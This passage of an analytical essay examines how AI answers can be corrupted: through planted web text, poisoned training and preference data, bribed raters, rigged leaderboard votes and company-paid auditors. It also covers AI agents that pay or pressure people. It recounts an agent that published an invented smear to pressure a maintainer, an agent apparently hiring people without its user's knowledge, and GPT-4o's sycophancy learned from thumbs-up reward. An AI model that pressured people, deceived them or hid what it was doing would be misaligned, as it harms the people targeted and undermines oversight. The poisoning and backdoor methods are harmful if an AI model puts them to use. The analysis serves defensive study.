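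The agents saw only a short extract from most pages, so the 13 words made up a large part of what they read from an altered page. When the researchers supplied full Reddit discussions and planted longer passages in three pages, between 18% and 31% of reports named the invention. In that test, the planted text made up less than 4% of everything the agents had retrieved.

Success also varied with the subject. Once the agents had received the text, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in only 0% to 30%. For 460 questions about health supplements with little evidence behind them, Co-STORM received the altered text 21.5% of the time and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported that people were already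 using the forum to try to influence AI answers, though this does not show that the attempts worked.

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without putting false text on the real web, so they only counted citations in the agents' reports. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may retrieve fewer such pages, reject them later or avoid citing them. The count suggests that Google's agent is more exposed, but it doesn't show that either agent would repeat a planted claim.

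The three open agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to write their reports. A newer model might give less weight to an unknown product mentioned only once. The collapse in *The Synthetic Web* is a reason not to assume this, although that test placed a whole article in the top position.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these researchers paid or threatened a real source. Zhang and colleagues modelled a stranger who adds a sentence to somebody else's page, which is closer to spam than to capturing a source. The purifier reviewer controls her whole page, so a false claim there would not compete with other people's comments.

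The experiments also leave out moderators and editors. If moderators removed a random two-thirds of planted comments before any search engine copied them, the attack's success rate on Co-STORM would fall from about 31% to about 10%. Deletion would do little against a captured reviewer, because nobody else edits her site.

In most of the training experiments, researchers put their documents straight into the training data without filtering them, although a developer's filters would probably remove many backdoor documents full of random text. Graf and colleagues studied filtering, but separately from the effect of planted text and with only one developer's filters.

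The largest uncertainty for widely discussed subjects is how much contrary evidence a planted claim can overcome. Nothing in the training data contradicted the trigger phrase, the bird names or the number lists. A more useful experiment would train models on a fixed number of false reviews of an invented purifier, alongside ten, a hundred or a thousand honest ones. If the false reviews worked equally well in all three cases, their number would matter most, as it does for backdoors. If they worked less well as honest reviews were added, a developer could protect a subject by collecting more independent reports about it.

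All of these experiments add text, so they provide little evidence about suppression. The closest is the test with one-sided documents, in which the answers shifted even though the collection still contained the opposing arguments. Researchers could study suppression directly by removing every report of one true fact from a small training corpus or a set of search results, then restoring the reports one at a time. For the purifier, this would show whether a single honestly reported ozone measurement is enough to bring the warning back.

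## Raters, auditors and other people who judge AI systems

In those experiments, the model read the planted text. A company that wanted to change a chatbot could instead pay the people who judge it, such as raters, auditors and visitors who vote on public leaderboards.

### How a rating becomes training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst. From these rankings the model that predicts raters' preferences, called a *reward model*, learned to give every answer a score, r. The scores have to match how often raters prefer one answer to another:

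chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Raters should choose each of two answers with equal scores half the time, and should choose an answer that scores one point more than its rival about 73% of the time. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot so that its new answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Raters therefore influence far more answers than they see, including some on subjects they never rated.

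The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a dishonest rater could go unnoticed. If a contractor reversed every twentieth rating, their agreement with colleagues would fall only to about 71%.

Suppose 20 comparisons out of 30,000 concern the ozone-emitting air purifier, and honest raters prefer the answer with the ozone warning 70% of the time. If the manufacturer controls a share f of those 20 ratings and always has them marked the other way, the warning wins in

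0.7 × (1 − f)

of the comparisons. That falls below half once f passes 29%, so six corrupted ratings would be enough, or 0.02% of the whole set. If honest raters preferred the warning 90% of the time, the manufacturer would need nine. In practice a reward model doesn't learn about each product separately. Thousands of other comparisons may have taught it that safety warnings are good, and six ratings might not outweigh them. The manufacturer would also have trouble finding out which raters were going to see those 20 comparisons.

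Some developers now use fewer human ratings. The Olmo 3 team, for example, built many of its comparisons by pairing an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark. Both methods leave fewer ratings for a briber to buy, but it is harder for software to mark an answer about whether a purifier is safe in a bedroom than to mark a sum.

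### Experiments with corrupted ratings

Most experiments on corrupted ratings date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now small and old. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr imagined a rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. With 0.5% of the ratings corrupted, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The chatbot was harder to corrupt. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the secret word reliably unlocked harmful answers only once about 5% of the ratings were corrupted.

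If 40 raters share the work equally, two of them supply 5% of it. With 1,000 raters, the attacker would need 50.

A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that corrupting 0.5% of the data could be enough with this method, compared with at least 4% with the older one. They reached the lower figure by picking out the comparisons with the most influence on the model, whereas a bribed rater has to take whatever comparisons arrive.

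*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a manufacturer would want. The researchers added comparisons that rewarded a model for mentioning a chosen person or organisation in a favourable or unfavourable way. Adding 1% to 5% to the original data was enough to make the model do this. But the researchers wrote the answers as well as choosing between them, whereas many raters can only choose between answers that a model has already written. Those raters can't reward praise for the purifier unless one of the answers contains it.

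Someone who only wanted to make a chatbot worse could give careless ratings. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising the share of wrong ratings by 10 percentage points could lower the rate at which a model's answers beat another model's by 30 percentage points. A developer would probably notice a drop that large, even without knowing its cause.

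Ordinary users also rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed how one user could exploit this. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then clicks thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. After the researchers trained a model on such feedback, it was more likely to repeat the false claim to people who had never asked it to choose. They used this method to plant invented facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits. They did the training themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would get past a commercial developer's checks.

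User feedback has changed a commercial model's behaviour without anyone being bribed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the chatbot began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable test results from users.

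### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards influence which models people buy and what developers aim for. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that visitors can't simply support a favourite. It then turns the votes into a ranking with essentially the same formula that a reward model uses.

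In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that they could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. This lets an attacker vote for a chosen model whenever it appears. In an offline copy of the leaderboard site, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

However, any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons on Chatbot Arena, because the site had over 190 models, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to sit through about 100,000 comparisons to cast a thousand votes on one model. Min and colleagues found that an attacker can work faster by also voting against the model's closest rivals when they face other models, because every vote affects the whole ranking. Using 1.7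 million past votes, they showed that a few hundred extra votes could raise a model's rank.

Chatbot Arena's operators worked with Huang and colleagues on defences. The site already blocked some bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. The operators began adding user logins and a test to tell people from software. These measures hinder fake crowds much more than paid voters, who can log in and pass the test. Some people would have a reason to pay for votes, because Polymarket, the betting site whose users threatened Emanuel Fabian, has taken bets on which company would top this leaderboard. Both studies simulated their attacks, so they don't show that anyone has moved the real ranking for money.

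A developer can also raise its ranking without tampering with votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each got a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. They had already changed their rules in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released to the public.

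### The labour market behind the ratings

AI companies often buy ratings from contractors, which recruit workers around the world, so the developer may never deal with the people who judge its model. In an early example, workers in Kenya labelled abusive text for a safety filter rather than comparing answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, *Time*, 2023) reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay a contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

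A full-time worker paid $2 an hour earns about $4,160 a year. Some AI work pays far more, especially in rich countries, and this difference has led people to buy and sell accounts.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates the trade in accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Most of the accounts are for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya or India earns more by using a European or American account. The account's owner supplies an identity document and a phone number, and splits the pay with the worker, who connects through a *residential proxy*, a service that makes the connection appear to come from a home in the right country.

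The reporters posed as buyers, sellers and account owners. A man using the name Felix asked one of them to open an Outlier account with Spanish documents and said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. His WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members. Another seller asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, then demanded $30 more for software to avoid fraud checks, and then another $50. The reporters paid the first two sums but never received the account. When they offered a worker 40% of an account's earnings, he replied that a Canadian owner gave him 50%.

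These people had reasons to exaggerate, and at least one was a swindler, so their numbers are weak evidence of how many ratings come from rented accounts. But the reporters got as far as Outlier's request for a photo of the identity document before they stopped. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had become stricter, and a Kenyan who called himself Mugo complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts.

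Mugo's complaint, if true, matters for bribery because a developer may ask several raters to judge the same answers and treat their agreement as a safeguard. If one manager runs 40 accounts, their ratings may not be independent, and a briber might need only the manager's consent. A platform that paid workers for agreeing with the majority would also be vulnerable to the conditional bribe that Buterin described for voting panels.

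No public record shows that anyone has bribed a rater to change an AI system's answers, and the account trade is not evidence that someone has. The workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed wanted wages, and to keep an account they had to submit work the platform would accept. One said that staying on the platform was "all about quality of the work submitted". A briber would also have to find the right raters, and raters don't advertise whose model they are judging. But a corrupt rating may leave no trace except a click that looks like an honest difference of opinion, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that there are none.

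In one recorded case, a developer used money to keep critics quiet, but the critics were employees. Piper's *Vox* article *ChatGPT Can Talk, But OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Some of them were among the few people outside the company who knew how it tested its models.

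### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid judges comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants that could cause serious pollution had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measured what came out of their chimneys and drains. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client to a more lenient one.

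Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and, for about half of them chosen at random, changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
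- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers also had readings repeated at these plants, so they could compare the auditors' reports with what the plants actually emitted.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The true figure was 59%, and many of the false readings lay just below the limit. A clean report was therefore almost useless to the regulator. Even if the seven plants reported out of every 100 were all over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%.

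Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

When the researchers measured emissions at the end of the trial, plants under the new arrangement also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a typical plant in this group would be cleaner than about 58% of those under the old arrangement. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could close them. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

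The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment alone might do little if nobody repeats the measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could invent them without visiting the plant. The reports also went to a regulator with the power to punish. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports a related experiment by the same four researchers, found that many more inspections of plants in Gujarat led to only slightly better compliance, because the regulator mostly reserved its penalties for extreme violations.

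### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

AI companies are now setting up audits that resemble Gujarat's usual arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on each company's models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

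The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Each company hires its own auditor. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord does not name one. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave these questions open.

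| | Gujarat, usual arrangement | Gujarat, changed arrangement | AI accord, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
| **Who pays** | The plant | A central pool | Normally the AI company |
| **Repeat measurements** | No routine checks | Engineers repeat a random fifth | Not required |
| **What the fee depends on** | The auditor's deal with the plant | Accuracy, in the second year | The auditor's deal with the company |

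Anthropic has published the most about its arrangements. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company, testing models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it believes the money should come from a shared pool or from government. Anthropic says neither source of funding exists yet.

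Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This gives it some independence, since Anthropic would not want to lose such a customer over an unwelcome report. But Accenture also helps other businesses use AI, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt that work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set a stricter standard. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

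In October Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A direct fee seems to conflict with that rule if it makes up a large part of an evaluator's income.

#### The argument for company-paid audits

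The main argument for letting companies pay their auditors is that the alternative, for now, may be no audit. A shared fund needs somebody to collect and divide the money, and a government programme needs a budget. Companies also have to let auditors see trade secrets and information that could help attackers, and they may share more with a firm they have chosen. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord's path towards self-regulation a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

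Companies normally pay their financial auditors too, but professional standards and the threat of losing a licence restrain auditors who might otherwise favour their clients. Desai argues that AI auditing needs similar rules, including disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. The open letter doesn't rule out company payment either, only pay that depends on the findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

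#### The argument against

Plants in Gujarat could put pressure on auditors without making the fee depend on the findings, because they could hire someone else the next year. An AI company that promises to pay an auditor regardless of the findings can also choose a different one when the contract ends, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid findings the company would dislike. Banning contingent fees therefore removes only the most direct form of the problem.

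Competition between auditors could make this worse. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor warns that those who do the job properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Competition made silence more expensive to buy in Besley and Prat's model, but here it makes a favourable report cheaper, because the company needs only one auditor to agree, just as a paper mill needs only one editor.

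The company can also influence a report without asking the evaluator to write anything false. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow assignment and finds nothing wrong, leaving customers to assume that the whole system is safe. Such a report misleads by omission, like the purifier review that left out the ozone figure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

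Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks. He said they then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This influence comes from friendship rather than payment or pressure, so central funding would not prevent it, though moving auditors between companies might.

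#### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The trial is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt reports, but it does not show how large the effect will be in AI. Gujarat's auditors measured a quantity that had a legal limit and that a second engineer could measure again. AI auditors have no agreed limit for how safe a model must be, and their tests are harder to repeat. Krywko reports that the research group Transluce found models behaving slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. Two honest auditors could therefore get different results, and paying a bonus for matching the second auditor's result might reward the wrong auditor.

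Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. An expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in computer security, and some evaluators already have ties to one of the six companies. A shared fund looks more practical. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the firms it oversees. An evaluator paid by such a body would no longer depend on one company's goodwill, though the companies could still jointly press the body to be lenient with all of them.

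Some repeat testing is possible without a new institution. Anthropic could have METR and Accenture separately test a sample of the same safeguards and let both publish their results. The open letter asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree. Two auditors who want to keep Anthropic as a client might both be lenient, so the check would work better if someone other than Anthropic chose the second auditor.

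## AI agents that pay or pressure people

An AI company that wants a lenient audit has staff who can negotiate one. With some money and an email account, an AI agent could approach an auditor, a rater or a reviewer in the same way. Who is to blame, and how to prevent it, depends on whose idea it was. Three situations are possible at the company that makes the air purifier:

- **A person runs the campaign.** The marketing director tells an agent to offer 500 reviewers $50 each to leave out the ozone figure.
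- **The agent chooses the means.** The director only asks for better reviews, and the agent decides by itself to pay or threaten the reviewers.
- **The agent wants something for itself.** It pays or threatens people to get money of its own, for example, or to avoid a shutdown.

There is fairly good evidence that people use software to hire strangers for dishonest work. While doing an assigned task, one agent probably used pressure without being instructed to. The evidence about agents seeking influence for themselves comes mostly from laboratory tests.

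### How agents hold and send money

As Grigera Naón explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026), a developer who wants an agent to buy things usually gives it an allowance. The developer loads a digital wallet with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The agent pays for live data, computing power or help from a more capable model as it works, without asking anyone to approve each purchase. The most widely used standard for such payments is x402, which makes payment part of an ordinary web request. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced it in May 2025.

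The blockchain analysis firms Chainalysis and TRM Labs have both counted these payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, gives TRM's figures, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds early results for a rival standard, the Machine Payments Protocol:

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Total value | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | x402 on one blockchain, Base | over 138 million | not given | over 87% below 10 cents |
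| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | average of 26 cents |
| Visa | x402, adjusted volume | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | average of 14 cents |
| Visa | Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks | about 115,000 | about $25,000 | average of 22 cents |

These totals overstate how much agents do. Hodge found that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments does not measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high count can easily manufacture one.

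Agents can already pay people, at least in small amounts. Agents' payments mostly buy services from other software, and 14 cents is too little to bribe a reviewer. But a wallet that can send 14 cents to a data service can also send $25 to a person if the developer has put enough money in it.

### Tasks for hire on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. The person or agent posting a task sets the price and number of workers, and the site holds the payment until the poster approves the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks visible on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of these, 204 were posted through the ordinary website and 99 (32.7%) through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks directly.

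Two people separately read all the tasks and sorted the abusive ones into six kinds:

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
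| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The table adds up to 35 tasks, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive tasks when they test ways to screen them out. Their median price of $25 per worker covers honest tasks as well as abusive ones. Manipulating social media was much cheaper. One campaign offered $1 each to as many as 500 people, or at most $500 in total.

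Few of these tasks involved capturing a source, because a stranger who follows an account for $1 has no reputation to sell. But a group of these workers can fake popular support while being real people, like the paid voters who could get past Chatbot Arena's checks. They could also be paid to recommend a purifier on Reddit.

A task that arrives through a programmatic channel may still have been a person's idea. A person can write a task and submit it with a software key, or tell a chatbot exactly what to post. A simple script containing no AI can post a task every half minute. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some tasks told workers to send their results to an address that only works on the hirer's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But these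 signs show only that software posted the tasks, and a person who wants 100 fake accounts has an obvious reason to automate the request. An agent's task can also be mistaken for a person's, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor.

The best sign that an agent chose to pay people was an account called "Cursor Agent", which posted seven programming and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. An AI programming assistant may have chosen to hire people for parts of its assignment without its user knowing, though the work was legitimate.

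It is also unclear how many people received any money. Mehta and Deshkumar report both that 97.4% of tasks were at least partly filled and that workers had filled only 0.8% of the available places. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but the hirer never accepted the application or paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a similar experience. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, which is close to paid insertion, and never got a reply.

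Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which a researcher downloaded RentAHuman's data in February. He found no completed bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and contrasts them with RentAHuman, so its account needs some caution. Futurism reported that a few weeks after the site's launch some people seemed to be getting work, mostly holding signs in public. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The early records are good evidence that people or agents made dishonest offers, but they give little sign that many workers completed the jobs and got paid.

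### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

The best-documented case of pressure by an agent involved no money. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a change that would make the code slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work continuously with little supervision.

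Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every new contribution, and because he had set this job aside for beginners to learn from. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long, drew on research into Shambaugh and included invented facts. He believes it was meant to shame him into accepting the code.

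In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a smear campaign works because the target hears the threat before deciding. The agent seems to have given Shambaugh no warning, so its post could work only if he changed his mind or other maintainers became afraid to reject its code.

#### The operator's account

The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In messages that Shambaugh published, the owner describes the agent as a social experiment. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. The owner rarely sent it more than ten words at a time. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After complaints arrived, the owner told the agent only to "act more professional" and left it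 running.

The owner also shared the instruction file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and "Don't stand down". It prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. It contained no order to retaliate and no tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the owner did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. The agent's combative character therefore came either from the owner or from the agent's own edits.

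#### Doubts about who was in charge

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. It also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have. It later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a human troublemaker.

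None of this shows what the owner was doing in the hour that mattered. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said someone could have steered the agent part of the time, but not all of it. The owner is anonymous, had a reason to play down their role, and could have made up the instruction file.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the owner ordered the attack, because cheap and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. That is true for the victims, but the distinction matters for prevention. Punishing people who order attacks would deter owners from ordering them. It would not deter an owner who gave no order and wasn't paying attention, unless the law also made owners responsible for what their agents do unsupervised.

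#### What happened afterwards

The attack failed, and Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to accept from anyone. But about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked straight to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI system had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. He suspects that a chatbot made them up because it could not read his side of the story on his blog, which blocks AI agents from crawling it.

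Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised that an AI agent had written the post, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to write a reply the same day. A reviewer who knew nothing about agents might have thought a dangerous stranger had written it and given in.

### Whether agents make capture cheaper

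The argument that agents make capture easier has three premises: agents reduce the cost of finding sources and bargaining with them, this makes many small deals worthwhile, and an agent's involvement makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

Agents can certainly contact a lot of people. Heute's *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam* (2026) reports that thousands of them have been filling social media inboxes with offers of paid services. How much this saves a buyer depends on what the sources want. Suppose a company plans to pay 1,000 forum members $25 each. Finding and persuading each one costs $30 in staff time, or 50 cents if an agent does it:

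Staff: 1,000 × ($30 + $25) = $55,000

Agent: 1,000 × ($0.50 + $25) = $25,500

The agent cuts the total cost by more than half. If every source wanted $2,000, it would save only about 1.5%. These prices are invented, but agents should save the largest share with people who accept small sums, and almost nothing with a respected reviewer or a television channel. Agents also may not reduce the other burdens of making a deal, such as the risk of prosecution.

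Agents probably reduce the effort of pressuring people much more than the expense of paying them. A $25 bribe costs $25 whoever offers it, whereas a personal attack takes mostly research and writing, which agents can do. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people.

Many small deals also create many witnesses. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing the offer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is

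1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At 1 in 100, exposure is almost certain. A company that approaches a single reviewer has only one person to worry about.

#### Who is responsible

A published offer may not identify the buyer. RentAHuman labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task from a programmatic channel, so workers could not tell who or what was hiring them. JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the law isn't ready for agents that hire people, though it notes that an agent usually works for a company or developer. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe an attack that they did not observe, in which someone hides instructions in a page to make another person's agent hire workers. Investigators who traced the payment would then find the wrong person.

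MJ Rathbun's owner switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. OpenAI uncovered two of the influence operations described earlier because the people behind them used ChatGPT. If other operators split their work between companies, each company will see less evidence of what they are doing.

Payments made by agents can leave better records than cash. Chainalysis and TRM Labs could count the payments because blockchains are public, and a wallet that sends $25 to 1,000 strangers leaves a clear pattern. Blockchains record wallet addresses instead of names, but businesses that exchange stablecoins for dollars often have to identify their customers. Google's payment standard, AP2, checks that a user has authorised an agent's purchase, which could connect a payment to a person, though a dishonest buyer would choose a different standard.

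Marketplaces could also check who is hiring and what for. RentAHuman offers to verify workers' profiles, but this doesn't help workers find out who is paying them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 tasks, only one of which was harmless. They wrote the rules after reading the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful buyer could also reword a request to avoid being flagged.

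#### Refusal and fabrication

People can also turn down an agent's offer. When Rogers hesitated over an offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, an agent called Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which he found repellent. An agent can pester people at almost no cost, but recipients may come to treat all such offers as spam.

Workers who need money may be less choosy about the jobs they accept. One request for fraudulent accounts attracted 87 applications. Someone with an anonymous account risks little by accepting, while a reviewer risks a reputation that took ten years to build. The people an agent can hire most easily are therefore likely to be those whose statements are trusted least.

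An agent that wants to insert claims into the data can usually write the posts itself for less than it would cost to hire a few workers, so paying people makes sense mainly when the posts need real accounts or an established reputation. To suppress the reviewer's ozone figure, the agent has to persuade, pay or frighten her, because invented text won't make her delete it. Agents reduce the expense of frightening people more than the expense of paying them, so pressure on the only person who has reported a fact seems a more serious danger than mass bribery.

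This reasoning depends on costs that the RentAHuman records and the matplotlib case do not measure. In an experiment, researchers could have people and agents make the same offers to volunteers, then compare the cost per acceptance and how many volunteers reported the offer.

### Agents that want influence for themselves

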